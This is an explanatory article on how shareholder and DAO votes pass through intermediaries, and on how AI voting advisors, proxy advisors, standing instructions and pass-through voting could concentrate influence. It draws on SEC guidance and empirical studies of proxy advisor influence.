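# AI Voting Advisors and the Concentration of Influence in Shareholder and DAO Votes

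## How shareholder and DAO votes pass through intermediaries

In January 2026, JPMorgan Chase's asset management arm stopped using outside firms for advice on voting its clients' shares in American companies and replaced them with Proxy IQ, an in-house artificial intelligence (AI) platform, according to a company memo described in ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*. The unit manages more than $4 trillion and the platform analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, so one system's output can now influence votes on directors, pay and mergers at thousands of companies.

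Shareholders elect a company's directors and approve or reject its major transactions. Members of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a blockchain-based organization that usually has no board or managers, vote on its software, fees and treasury, mostly in proportion to the tokens they hold. In both settings, someone other than the holder often casts the vote or decides how to cast it. Delegated governance is a general name for systems in which most votes work this way. An AI voting advisor is an AI system that reads a proposal and either recommends a vote or casts it. People and firms already do this job, and the power that comes with it depends on its place in the voting process.

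### A corporate ballot, from company to tally

In 2025 Goldman Sachs asked shareholders to approve its executives' pay, which included $80 million retention grants for the chief executive and the chief operating officer. Suppose a teacher has retirement savings in a J.P. Morgan Asset Management fund that holds Goldman shares. Half a dozen parties handle the ballot for those shares, but the teacher never receives it.

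The company first sets a meeting date and a record date, which determines who may vote, and sends out materials describing each item. Most shareholders do not attend the meeting, so nearly all votes are cast by proxy, meaning the shareholder has authorized someone else to vote.

Goldman's register is of little help in finding the voters. *Concept Release on the U.S. Proxy System* (2010), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, traced the whole route. The vast majority of investors are beneficial owners, who hold shares through a broker or bank and are not named on the company's books. Shares on deposit at the Depository Trust Company, the central depository, are registered under the name Cede & Co. For each meeting, the depository signs an "omnibus proxy" that passes its voting rights to the brokers and banks that keep shares with it, about 400 of them in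 2010. No law requires it to do so, and a Delaware court that looked into the matter that year found only that it was common practice.

An individual with a brokerage account would now get a voting instruction form, fill it in, and have the broker vote as instructed. The teacher doesn't get a form, because the fund is the beneficial owner of the Goldman shares and the teacher owns only a stake in the fund. The fund leaves the voting to its asset manager, the firm that invests its money.

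An asset manager with thousands of holdings follows a voting policy, its written rules for each kind of proposal. It also frequently buys research and recommendations from a proxy advisor, such as Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or Glass Lewis, and some clients authorize the advisor to submit their votes as well. JPMorgan's staff had stopped seeing advisors' recommendations by the 2025 season, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). They disagreed about executive pay at Goldman Sachs. Some portfolio managers accepted the plan because the chief operating officer might otherwise leave, while others thought the chief executive's grant was unjustified, so the firm split its vote. It rarely does this, and reported split votes on 2,198 of the 100,672 proposals it voted on that year, about 2 percent.

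Once managers have decided how to vote, they enter their votes on an electronic platform, which a proxy advisor may supply. Glass Lewis lets clients of its Viewpoint platform fill in ballots in advance based on their own policy and submit them automatically at a time they choose, which saves thousands of manual entries a season. A proxy service provider then collects the instructions for the brokers and banks. One such provider, Broadridge, said in 2010 that it handled over 98 percent of this work in the US. Finally, a tabulator checks the totals against the depository's records and counts the votes, which in Goldman's case showed 66 percent support for the pay plan.

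Nobody could identify the teacher's part of that result, because the depository holds shares in bulk without assigning particular shares to particular investors. A broker that has lent out some of its customers' shares may also have to decide which customers' instructions to count.

### A DAO proposal, from forum to execution

A DAO keeps its rules in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, and distributes voting rights as tradable tokens. It holds no annual meeting, and proposals come up all year. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, has one of the longer proposal procedures covered in *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025). Its procedure includes most of the stages found elsewhere.

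A member who wants a change first raises it on the ENS forum, where others comment. The member then posts a draft in a public repository, and a paid contributor checks that it meets the DAO's requirements before scheduling a vote on Snapshot. Snapshot is a website that records votes off the blockchain, so voters pay no transaction fees. Han and colleagues cite a figure of 96 percent for the share of DAOs that use it. The author of a Snapshot proposal writes the choices and sets their order. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026) point out in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* that, by default, everyone can see the proposer's identity, each vote and the running tally while voting is open.

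DAOs weight votes by the number of tokens each voter holds. The system typically fixes each holder's weight when someone creates a proposal, so that Alice can't vote with her tokens and then send them to Bob to vote again. Holders who don't want to follow the debates can assign their weight to a delegate, which may be a person, a firm or a program.

If the ENS proposal passes on Snapshot, its author has to turn it into executable code for a second vote on the blockchain. Submitting it requires 100,000 delegated ENS tokens, or the help of a delegate who has that many, so delegates can decide what reaches the ballot and whether it passes. Many DAOs also set a quorum, a minimum turnout below which the result doesn't count. Bancor, a trading protocol, required 20 percent for changes to pool fees and 35 percent for governance questions, while the lending protocol MakerDAO required none.

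After an on-chain vote passes, a timelock usually delays the change, in most cases for a few days, but for a week or more if the change affects core contracts. The contract then carries out the change without further approval. If a DAO votes only on Snapshot, a core team or a group of signatories has to make the change, and signatories can refuse.

### Owning, casting and influencing votes

Owning a vote means holding the share or token that carries it. Casting a vote means submitting the choice that the tabulator or smart contract will count, and influencing a vote means changing that choice. Different parties often do these three things. For example, an institution that lends out its shares before the record date normally gives the borrower the vote too, and a DAO delegate casts votes on tokens that belong to other people.

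Influence is the easiest of these to accumulate because it requires no purchase or transfer. Brian Daly, the SEC's director of investment management, is a critic of the proxy advisors. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech to New York lawyers, Daly (2026) complained that they had gained sway over public companies "without having to buy a single share of stock."

Suppose a company has 1,000 shareholders who own 0.1 percent each, and 300 of them follow the same advisor's recommendation. The advisor owns no shares, yet 30 percent of the vote moves together. To defeat the recommendation, more than 50 of the remaining 70 percentage points must go the other way, which is over 71 percent of the other shareholders. In general, if a share *s* of all votes follows the advisor, the opposing fraction of the rest must exceed 0.5/(1 − *s*). That is about 56 percent when *s* is 10 percent.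 Once *s* reaches half, the other shareholders can't defeat the recommendation even if they all oppose it.

This arithmetic gives an upper limit on influence, since some of the 300 would have voted the same way without advice. Influence is the difference the advice makes, so counting matching votes isn't enough to measure it.

The same difficulty appears in DAO data. Balietti and colleagues analyzed 127,281 Snapshot proposals from 2020 to 2023 and found that the choice the proposal's author voted for received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than otherwise similar choices. Some of that gap comes from the author's own tokens. In the proposals where the researchers could exclude those tokens, the author's advantage fell from 45.6 to 29.7 points, so about two thirds of it came from other voters. Those voters may have deferred to the author, or authors may mostly propose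 what the community already wants, in which case the author's visible vote changed little. The study measures an association, which doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it shows that an author's tokens are a poor guide to how much support the author's choice will get.

### Three roles for an AI system

An AI system can inform a voter, supply the default vote, or cast the vote. The quickest way to tell which is to ask what happens if the voter does nothing.

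If the system only informs, a person still has to read the summary or recommendation and then enter a vote. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) partly fits this category, since it describes language models that summarize proposals and write separate recommendations for different kinds of stakeholder. For corporate votes, Daly (full speech in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC investment management head addresses proxy voting*, 2026) pictured an agent that would read hundreds of proxy statements, compare them with an investment firm's stated values and draft recommendations at almost no cost.

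When a system's choice is the default, it is already on the ballot and goes out unless somebody changes it. Daly observed that many investment firms use the recommendations of human proxy advisors as their default instructions, and that although firms can override them, overriding any default takes effort. An AI system that pre-fills ballots would have the same advantage.

When the system casts the vote, no person reviews the individual proposal. The holder writes the rules beforehand and can withdraw the system's authority to vote. On the UOMI Network, a blockchain project, agents already vote for token holders under preset rules, and *DAO-AI* (2025) mentions proposals for personalized voting agents at Arbitrum, a blockchain network with a DAO.

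| Role | If the voter does nothing | Place in a company vote | Place in a DAO vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | No vote follows from the advice | Research by the proxy advisor or asset manager; a shareholder's own reading before returning the form | Forum discussion; the days before a Snapshot or on-chain vote |
| Supplying the default | The AI system's choice goes out | Pre-filled ballots on the voting platform | A tool that prepares a holder's or delegate's vote and sends it unless they object |
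| Casting | The AI system's choice goes out, with no review stage | Submission under authority from the asset manager or shareholder | The delegate's seat, or an agent with permission to vote a holder's tokens |

Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, propose that DAOs move through stages as trust grows. First people score the options, then AI agents score them while people keep the final decision, and finally the agents decide. In the middle stage, the agents' scores can either inform people's decisions or become the default outcome. The difference matters a lot because people may not use a final say that takes effort. Daly said that AI that can carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

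A voter may also get AI-assisted advice without choosing an AI system. In September, Dina (2026) reported in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* that Glass Lewis is merging with a technology company.

### Homogenization and capture

Homogenization is the loss of variety in votes when many voters rely on the same or similar advice. Capture is control or steady influence over an advisor by a party with an interest in the votes it guides. Critics of proxy advisors often make both complaints together, though evidence for one does not establish the other. *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank hostile to the firms' influence, objects to "robovoting", in which investors follow an advisor's recommendations automatically, and also argues that voters with strong social aims can capture the recommendations.

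AI voting advice can homogenize votes even when nobody has captured the advisor. Suppose ten thousand shareholders ask the same AI model about a merger. The model isn't designed to mislead them, and nobody has paid to influence its answer. They all get the same answer, so if the model misreads the terms, they all vote on the same mistake.

A company could secretly pay five rival advisors to back one pay plan. The five might still disagree on most other votes, so their recommendations over a season would look varied. A business relationship might influence an advisor even without a bribe. The SEC noted in 2010 that some proxy advisory firms also sell consulting to companies, including help designing pay proposals that shareholders then vote on. In DAOs, an attacker can pay delegates or token holders directly. Researchers have designed smart contracts, known as Dark DAOs, that would automate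 the bribes, though Han and colleagues knew of no active case when they wrote.

Homogenization and capture need different remedies. More advisors would reduce homogenization, provided the new ones make different mistakes, but would not stop a buyer who can afford them all. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would not correct an honest shared mistake. But homogenization makes capture more attractive, because a buyer can then move many votes by winning over one advisor.

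### Where companies and DAOs differ

An asset manager that votes clients' shares owes them a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to vote in their best interest, and regulators can ask how it met that duty. By contrast, no regulatory framework governs DAO proposals, as Han and colleagues observe. It is also often unclear what a delegate owes the token holders it represents.

Most US shareholder proposals are advisory, so a board can decline to act on one that passes. Management's own proposals are generally binding, apart from advisory votes on pay. In a DAO, an on-chain vote can move money automatically. In 2022 an attacker used a $1 billion flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction, to get 67 percent of the votes in Beanstalk, a stablecoin protocol, and pass a proposal that drained $182 million. AI advice played no part in that attack, but the case shows why a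 mistaken recommendation could cost more in a DAO that executes votes automatically with little or no delay.

In a DAO, one person can run many blockchain addresses, so a dozen voting agents that agree may all belong to the same holder. DAO votes are usually public as they are cast, whereas US mutual funds disclose theirs once a year, by the end of August. An outsider could notice within hours that a group of addresses is voting the same way, but still not know who controls them.

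DAO votes also draw few voters. The Snapshot data that Balietti and colleagues used contain about 51 million votes, or roughly 400 per proposal, though the number varies widely between DAOs. A listed company can have many thousands of shareholders, even if a few institutions hold much of the stock. In a DAO of ordinary size, a voting agent with a few dozen users could swing a contested vote if those users held enough tokens.

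## Why voters hand over their votes, and what defaults do

Most small holders don't vote because studying a proposal takes far more effort than their likely individual gain justifies. What happens to their shares then depends on a default rule that someone else chose or that no one deliberately chose.

### What an hour of reading is worth

Suppose someone owns $10,000 of stock in a $100 billion company, and the ballot includes a merger that would raise the company's value by 1 percent. The right result is worth $100 to this shareholder. Their vote earns that $100 only if it decides the outcome, and one in a million is a generous guess at the chance for a holding this small. The expected benefit of voting well is therefore

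1/1,000,000 × $100 = $0.0001,

or a hundredth of a cent. If an hour with the merger documents costs $30 worth of time, reading them loses almost exactly $30. In general, reading pays only when *p* × *B* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of being decisive, *B* is the benefit of the better outcome to the holder, and *C* is the cost of working out which outcome that is. Rational apathy is the choice to stay uninformed when the sum comes out the other way. People also vote out of duty, or because a pay package annoys them, which is why turnout isn't zero.

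A pension fund with a $1 billion stake in the same company gains $10 million from the merger. Even if its vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome, its expected benefit is $10,000, enough to pay an analyst for several days.

The manager of an index fund, which holds every stock in a market index, may vote a stake just as large, but the $10 million belongs to the fund's investors. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) puts index fund fees at roughly 0.03 to 0.05 percent of assets a year. At 0.04 percent, a $10 million gain brings the manager $4,000 a year, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of that is worth $4. Rival funds that hold the same stock get the same gain without spending anything. The paper cites an estimate that BlackRock, which has the industry's largest team for overseeing companies, spends less than four person-days and $5,000 a year on a company for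 every $1 billion it has invested there.

Index funds vote on nearly everything, even though these numbers give them little reason to, largely because managers came to believe that the rules required it. Daly conceded in January that the SEC had contributed to this. Its past actions may have led investment advisers, the firms that manage clients' money, to treat proxy advisors' services as a regulatory safe harbor and as the cheapest way to cope in a "vote all proxies" environment. High turnout among institutions is therefore poor evidence that they read more than individuals do, because apathetic voters can just as easily vote without reading as not vote at all.

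DAO members face the same calculation. Snapshot made voting free, but reading proposals still takes time, which may help explain the roughly 400 votes per proposal in Balietti and colleagues' data.

### How low turnout magnifies a bloc

Individual investors in US companies vote about 30 percent of their shares, while institutions vote roughly 77 percent (Hunter 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). DAO turnout varies too much for one figure to be useful, but quorum rules as loose as Bancor's and MakerDAO's let a proposal pass without most of the voting power being cast.

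Absent voters make everyone else's votes count for more. Take a voting bloc, meaning a set of votes that move together, that holds a fraction *b* of all votes and always turns out. If a fraction *t* of the remaining votes turns out, the bloc's share of the votes cast is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *t*).

If a bloc holds 20 percent of a DAO's tokens and only a tenth of the other tokens vote, the bloc casts about 71 percent of the votes (0.20 out of 0.28), and the other voters cannot outvote it. If a bloc holds 15 percent of a company's shares and three quarters of the other shares vote, it casts only about 19 percent of the votes, but its opponents still need about 62 percent of the other votes to win.

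The bloc has a majority of the votes cast by itself once its fraction of the shares, *b*, exceeds *t*/(1 + *t*), where *t* is turnout among the other shares. The bloc needs 43 percent of the shares when that turnout is 75 percent, 23 percent when it is 30 percent, and just over 9 percent when it is 10 percent.

The formula assumes that the bloc always votes, which is more realistic for software than for people. A person who agrees with a campaign may forget to return the form, but an automated instruction goes out for every meeting. On average, one retail share with such an instruction therefore counts for more than three retail shares without one.

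### Standing instructions to follow the board

Companies have noticed these unused votes. According to the law firm BCLP's *SEC Staff Authorizes Use of Standing Voting Instructions by Retail Shareholders*, retail investors hold almost 40 percent of Exxon Mobil's shares but voted only 25 percent of those at the last annual meeting before the company proposed a remedy. Their unvoted shares made up about 30 percent of the company. The retail investors who did vote had backed the board 90 percent of the time over five years.

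Exxon's remedy was a retail voting program in which shareholders who enroll authorize the company to vote their shares as its board recommends. They give this standing instruction once, and it applies to later meetings unless they change it. It can cover every item or exclude special situations such as contested director elections and mergers, according to Sidley's *SEC Grants No Action Relief for Retail Voting Program* (2025). In September 2025 the SEC's staff sent Exxon a no-action letter, an assurance that the staff won't recommend enforcement. The staff had never before allowed a public company to run such a program.

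Two more letters followed in September 2026, to Goldman Sachs on the 28th and to Tesla on the 29th. The Tesla letter matters most because it covers any company that runs its program the same way. Tesla's shareholders can enroll at any time of year, and the company also envisions online "hubs" where investors could join several companies' programs at once. Goldman's program lets enrolled shareholders change their vote on a particular proposal.

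Goldman's 2025 pay vote shows roughly what such a program could do. Holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote, as Hunter recounts, and the plan got 66 percent of the votes cast. Out of every 100 shares, about 49.5 were voted for the plan, 25.5 were voted against it and 25 weren't voted. If all the shareholders who didn't vote had followed the board, support would have risen to 74.5 percent, giving the board a more comfortable margin but the same result.

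A program that votes silent shares with the board can reverse a close vote. Suppose that, of every 100 shares, 39 are voted for a proposal the board opposes, 36 are voted against it, and 25 are not voted. If the program enrolls a little over 3 of those 25, the proposal fails, even if no one who voted changes their mind.

Hu and colleagues tried to estimate how often this would happen. They recomputed about 645,000 items that US shareholders voted on from 2005 to 2025 and found that 1,439 outcomes would have changed if index funds had always followed the board. Scaling that figure to the shares that individuals hold, they estimated that 1,000 to 1,400 outcomes would have changed if every retail investor had joined an Exxon-style program, and 50 to 150 if 5 to 10 percent had. These estimates are rough because they had to assume that index funds had split their votes in the same proportions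 as all votes cast at the meeting, and that nobody would vote differently under new rules. They also assumed that individuals own about 15 percent of a large company. Retail investors own about twice that share of Goldman and even more of Exxon, so the effect should be larger than average at these early adopters.

The direction of the changes depends on whose recommendation is the default. All 1,439 changes favored management. When Hu and colleagues had the index funds follow ISS instead, 2,890 outcomes changed, and 96 percent of those changes went against management.

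Supporters of retail programs see them as a modest convenience. As Sidley (2025) puts the case, small investors have had to choose between reading every proxy and remaining bystanders, and a standing instruction gives them a third choice, which they can revoke and which probably matches how they would vote on routine items. The voting record gives this some support. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that 76 percent of voted retail shares are cast with management on every item. But nobody has measured the views of the programs' intended users, who are people who don't vote.

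Critics object mainly to the choices investors are offered. James McRitchie, an activist investor whom Hunter quotes, called the approved design "blatantly one-sided" and wanted investors to be able to set instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on pay. Several groups, including a Florida police pension fund, have complained that Exxon is recruiting retail votes to dilute institutional opposition.

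In 2022 the SEC fined a fund adviser, Toews Corporation, $150,000 for voting with management on every proposal at more than 200 meetings without reviewing the proposals. Exxon's program applies much the same rule and has the same effect on the tally. The legal difference is that Toews had a duty to consider its clients' interests, while shareholders who enroll are free to be careless with their own votes.

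### How a program could admit an AI advisor

On October 8, 2026, the SEC's staff answered some of the critics in new guidance. Companies don't have to offer instructions to vote against the board, but a program may let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations, with certain caveats.

An AI advisor could plausibly be that third party. This is an inference from the guidance, which Hunter describes as covering third parties in general, and the guidance's caveats may rule out some systems. The AI system would publish a recommendation on each item before the meeting, and the program would vote the enrolled shares to match. Under one of Tesla's proposed hubs, a shareholder might pick the same system for dozens of companies in one sitting, and the system would then in effect cast votes for people who had never opened a proxy statement.

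If Exxon's institutional shareholders vote at the average rate of 77 percent, about 56 of every 100 shares are voted, 46 by institutions and 10 by individuals. An AI advisor that signed up the holders of a tenth of the unvoted retail shares would add 3 more and control about 5 percent of the votes cast. If it signed up the holders of all of them, it would control 35 percent.

The larger figure is far-fetched, partly because the company runs the program. A board has little reason to offer its shareholders an advisor that might oppose it, and the October guidance doesn't require it to. Any AI advisors that boards did offer might well be the ones they found agreeable.

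### Choosing a policy once

In pass-through voting, the fund rather than the company lets investors choose how their portion of the fund's shares is voted, usually from a short menu of policies. The teacher in the J.P. Morgan fund, who never received a ballot, would get a say if the fund took part.

More than 900 US funds offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, runs the biggest program for individuals. Vanguard (2026) reported that the program grew from 82,000 participants with $9 billion in assets in 2025 to 507,000 with $151 billion in 2026. The program covers about $4 trillion, so participants hold a little under 4 percent of the eligible money.

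Participants' choices, weighted by assets, have moved around a good deal:

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Vanguard funds' own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones "wealth-focused" policy | not offered | not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis environmental, social and governance policy | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
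| Mirror voting | not offered | not offered | 1% | 1% |
| Not voting | 2% | 2% | withdrawn | withdrawn |

The apparent swing towards management between the last two columns mostly reflects who joined. The 2025 participants held only $9 billion, about 6 percent of the 2026 total, so nearly all the money in the 2026 column is new and the figures are little evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. Age is a better guide to real differences in preference. Among people with Vanguard accounts, 38 percent of those under 30 chose the Glass Lewis policy, compared with 16 percent of those aged 62 to 80.

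No policy has a majority, which is encouraging for anyone worried about homogenization. Still, each of these half a million people picked a rule for somebody else to apply, and none had to read a proposal. Two proxy advisors, Glass Lewis and Egan-Jones, wrote the rules that covered 34 percent of the participating assets in 2026. Nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors have also joined on behalf of more than a million savers, which adds another layer of delegation.

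Brav, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, recalculated close votes from 2024 and 2025 as if the program covered everything in Vanguard's index funds and all investors chose as the early participants had. Sixteen outcomes changed. Splitting up a large bloc helps whichever side the bloc had opposed. In 2024, two shareholder proposals that Vanguard had supported would have failed because so many participants followed the board. In 2025, the program would have helped activists by splitting up votes that Vanguard had cast against them.

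Brav and colleagues don't think this is clearly an improvement. Investors know what they want better than Vanguard does, but Vanguard knows more about the companies, so a program that divides the votes may reflect investors' wishes better but lose Vanguard's knowledge. They warn that a badly designed program could hand the power to proxy advisors, who have weak incentives to use it well. AI advisors pose the same danger, perhaps to a greater degree, because an AI system could offer each investor a personal policy while using one model to interpret every proposal.

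### Permission not to vote

On December 1, 2026, the SEC told investment advisers that they needn't vote if their clients agree. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* is aimed mainly at index funds and other strategies that follow a formula. An adviser and its client may agree that the adviser will never vote, vote only "abstain", or vote only on certain matters, such as mergers. The adviser must fully disclose the arrangement, and the client must give informed consent.

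The guidance also accepts pass-through voting and mirror voting, in which a fund votes its shares in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). SEC chairman Paul Atkins said voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule" that it was time to end. Two days later, he urged advisers to rely less on any single source of voting advice (EconoTimes, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*).

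The case for these options follows from the $4 calculation. A manager with almost no reason to study a ballot adds little information by voting, and paying a proxy advisor to fill in the ballot wastes the client's money. Macey (2026), in *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets*, argues that engaged investors with a view about a company should decide its votes.

One practical worry is that some meetings would miss quorum if index funds stayed away. The SEC cites a September 2026 version of the study by Hu and colleagues, which found that this would happen at about 3 percent of meetings. The June version put the figure at about 10 percent using each company's own quorum rule, and just under 4 percent if every company required only a third of its shares. The estimate depends a lot on the method, but even the low one would mean many failed meetings each year.

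An adviser can protect quorum by voting "abstain", because those shares count as present, but abstaining can change the result. Suppose 45 of 100 shares vote for a proposal, 35 vote against and an index fund abstains with 20. The proposal passes with 56 percent if the rule is a majority of votes for and against, but fails with 45 percent if the rule is a majority of shares present. *Mirroring the Market* (Atkinson and Macey, 2026) supports mirror voting but raises the related objection that simple proportional copying props up meetings that would otherwise lack a quorum.

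The guidance also affects anyone who follows a shared advisor. Suppose index funds hold 22 percent of a company, about the average in the data Hu and colleagues used, and an AI advisor's users hold 15 percent. If three quarters of the remaining shares vote, the users cast about 18 percent of the votes when the index funds vote and 24 percent when they don't. Mirror voting has the same effect as not voting, because the funds then split their votes in the same proportions as everyone else. So a rule meant to reduce the power of large fund managers and their advisors would increase the weight of any other bloc that keeps voting, including an automated one.

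### Whether cheap advice cures apathy

An optimist would say AI addresses the cause of the problem, since *C* in the formula is mostly the cost of reading. Dechert's *SEC IM Director Shares Views on Proxy Voting* lists AI-assisted analysis among the opportunities for advisers that Daly described in a January speech. If a summary takes a minute instead of an hour, the cost to the small shareholder falls from $30 to 50 cents.

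But 50 cents is still 5,000 times the expected benefit of a hundredth of a cent, so reading the AI system's summary isn't worthwhile either for someone with $10,000 in a large company. A standing instruction that takes no time after the first day might be worthwhile, but a shareholder who relies on one isn't reading anything.

A rational holder who wouldn't read a proposal has even less reason to check an AI advisor's recommendation about it. If the advisor is wrong on one proposal in ten, checking each recommendation still takes an hour with the documents, but the expected benefit falls by nine tenths because the check changes nothing on the other nine. Advice that is easy to get can therefore raise turnout without reducing apathy.

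Voting looks more worthwhile for mid-sized holders. If a holder has a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding a DAO vote, and the outcome is worth $500 to them, the expected benefit of voting is $5. That easily justifies spending a minute on a summary, though not an hour on reading. AI advice could therefore lead such holders to vote when they now don't, and DAOs and small companies probably have more of them than Exxon does.

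The evidence so far is indirect, and on balance it favors the pessimistic view. Retail investors voted 2 billion more shares in the 2026 season than in 2025, but they also owned 6 billion more, according to Broadridge data that Randall reports. Their usual 30 percent turnout would produce about the same increase. In a survey of 914 investors for Vanguard, 85 percent said that managers should consider their preferences, yet investors holding less than 4 percent of the eligible money have taken up the chance to express one. When institutions got cheap advice from proxy advisors, many used it to vote on everything without reading more.

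None of this tests AI advice directly, and a conversation with an AI system might engage people in a way that a menu of five policies doesn't. The retail programs could help settle the question, because Goldman's lets enrolled shareholders override the default on a single proposal. If companies published how often shareholders did so, and whether they did it more in contested votes, researchers could distinguish those who had delegated routine votes from those who had stopped paying attention.

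## What proxy advisors show about shared advice

Institutional investors have bought voting advice from the same few firms for decades, making proxy advisors the longest-running case of many voters relying on one source. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard's shareholders approved a $19 billion merger with Compaq by 51.4 percent to 48.6 percent. Observers largely credited the result to ISS, a proxy advisor that had recommended the deal. A shift of 1.5 percent of the votes would have reversed the outcome. ISS may well have swayed more votes than that, but the tally alone isn't enough to establish whether it did.

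### Three explanations for a matching vote

Suppose ISS recommends voting against a director who missed half the board's meetings, and 40 percent of the votes go against her. ISS may have persuaded those shareholders, or they may have read the attendance figures and reached the same view independently. ISS may also have adopted its attendance rule because clients complained about absent directors, in which case the clients influenced ISS.

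ISS offered a version of the second explanation in a 2012 statement, quoted in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016), that attributed the correlation to principles many investors share. There is also evidence for the third explanation. *The proxy advisory industry* (Shu, 2024) found that advisors are more likely to change their recommendations on particular directors and broad issues such as climate when many investors disagreed with the earlier ones.

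Press and academic accounts in the 2000s credited ISS with moving from 14 percent to more than a third of votes. Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, thought these figures included votes from investors who agreed with ISS but weren't persuaded by it. They studied uncontested director elections, and when they controlled for the facts about companies and directors that investors care about anyway, the apparent effect of an ISS recommendation fell to between 6 and 10 percent of votes. Of the other three advisors they examined, only Glass Lewis seemed to have any effect. They also concluded that much of ISS's influence came from gathering facts that its subscribers already considered important, a service most people would find harmless.

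The low estimate depends on a debatable assumption. Malenko and Shen explain that Choi and colleagues used individual investors' votes to represent how institutions would vote if ISS didn't exist. But individuals may be a poor stand-in for institutions. Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors*, cite a finding that ISS opposition is associated with a 51 percent difference in support among institutions and only a 2 percent difference among retail investors. Even without ISS, a pension fund might notice a bad pay plan that most individuals would miss.

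Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch could only narrow the effect of ISS's recommendations on pay votes to between 5.7 and 25 percentage points. A more precise estimate required a case in which ISS's recommendation changed for a reason unrelated to the merits of the proposal.

### The 25-point drop in say-on-pay support

Malenko and Shen found one in a rule that ISS used in 2010 and 2011 for say-on-pay proposals, which are advisory votes on executive pay. ISS first compared each company's one-year and three-year total shareholder returns with the medians for its industry. If both returns were below the median, ISS examined the pay plan in depth. If either was above, ISS usually examined the plan less closely.

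A company just below the median is much like one just above it and is unlikely to have noticeably worse pay practices. A company also can't easily arrange to land above the cutoff, because the cutoff depends on the share prices of all its competitors. But the companies just below it faced a much tougher review, so comparing the two groups comes close to an experiment in which ISS opposes some pay plans at random. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

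On a graph of the companies near the cutoff, the chance of a negative recommendation was about 20 percentage points higher just below the line, and average support for the pay plan was about 5 points lower. Falling below the line changed the recommendation for only about a fifth of the companies, so those companies must account for the whole drop in the average. The effect of a negative recommendation is therefore

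5 / 0.20 = 25 percentage points.

The formal estimates, based on 403 proposals very close to the cutoff, were between 25 and 27 points. Malenko and Shen then looked for the same drop in votes where the rule couldn't have caused it. They found none in 2012, after ISS had abandoned the rule, and none in votes for the same companies' directors. Executive pay didn't jump at the cutoff either.

In the full sample of 2,020 proposals, plans that ISS supported averaged 93.2 percent of the vote, and plans it opposed averaged 68.9 percent. This raw gap of 24 points is almost the same as the causal estimate. ISS's advice therefore seems to have caused most of the correlation between its recommendations and the results in these votes, and the sceptics who attributed that correlation to shared principles were mostly wrong.

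The estimate is most reliable for pay votes at companies near the cutoff in two particular years. Malenko and Shen argue that it probably applies more widely because the raw gap stayed between 25 and 29 points in other years. Their argument assumes that the raw gap is a good guide in those years too. They also mention a separate study of director elections that used another method and found 25 points, well above Choi and colleagues' range for the same kind of vote.

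ISS could move a quarter of the votes, but that rarely decided the result. Only 29 of the 256 pay plans it opposed failed. If 25 percent of the votes switch against a plan, a third of the remaining votes must also oppose it for it to fail. ISS therefore influenced outcomes mainly in contested votes, such as the Hewlett-Packard merger, where the other shareholders were already divided.

### Which investors follow, and how closely

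*Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (Iliev and Lowry, 2015) reports that more than a quarter of mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS, while others gave its advice little weight. The funds that relied on ISS least had more to gain from research and lower research costs. They also earned higher risk-adjusted returns, but this doesn't show that careful voting made them money, since a well-run fund may be good at both. In Iliev and Lowry's earlier summary (2013), the independent funds disagreed with ISS most on contentious votes.

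Shu came closer to measuring the effect of advice on individual funds. Mutual funds generally don't announce which advisor they use, but they have to file their votes with the SEC, and Shu noticed that the formatting of the filing reveals who prepared it. Shu could then compare how clients and non-clients voted on the same director, which held the director's merits constant. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 percentage points more likely than other investors to vote against. For Glass Lewis the difference was 13 points.

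Some of that difference may come from funds choosing an advisor they already agree with. Shu's comparison of voting platforms is less exposed to this problem because it compares investors who bought advice from both firms. Those who voted through ISS's platform agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those who used Glass Lewis's agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. The extra agreement probably has a lot to do with which recommendation was easier to submit.

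The investors that follow an advisor most closely are called robo-voters, and Larcker and Tayan set the threshold at 99.5 percent agreement. In 2020, 114 institutional investors that together controlled more than $5 trillion voted in lockstep with ISS or Glass Lewis. Shu found that robo-voting was spreading, particularly among smaller investors and those that offer index funds, which fits the earlier arithmetic about who gains least from reading a ballot.

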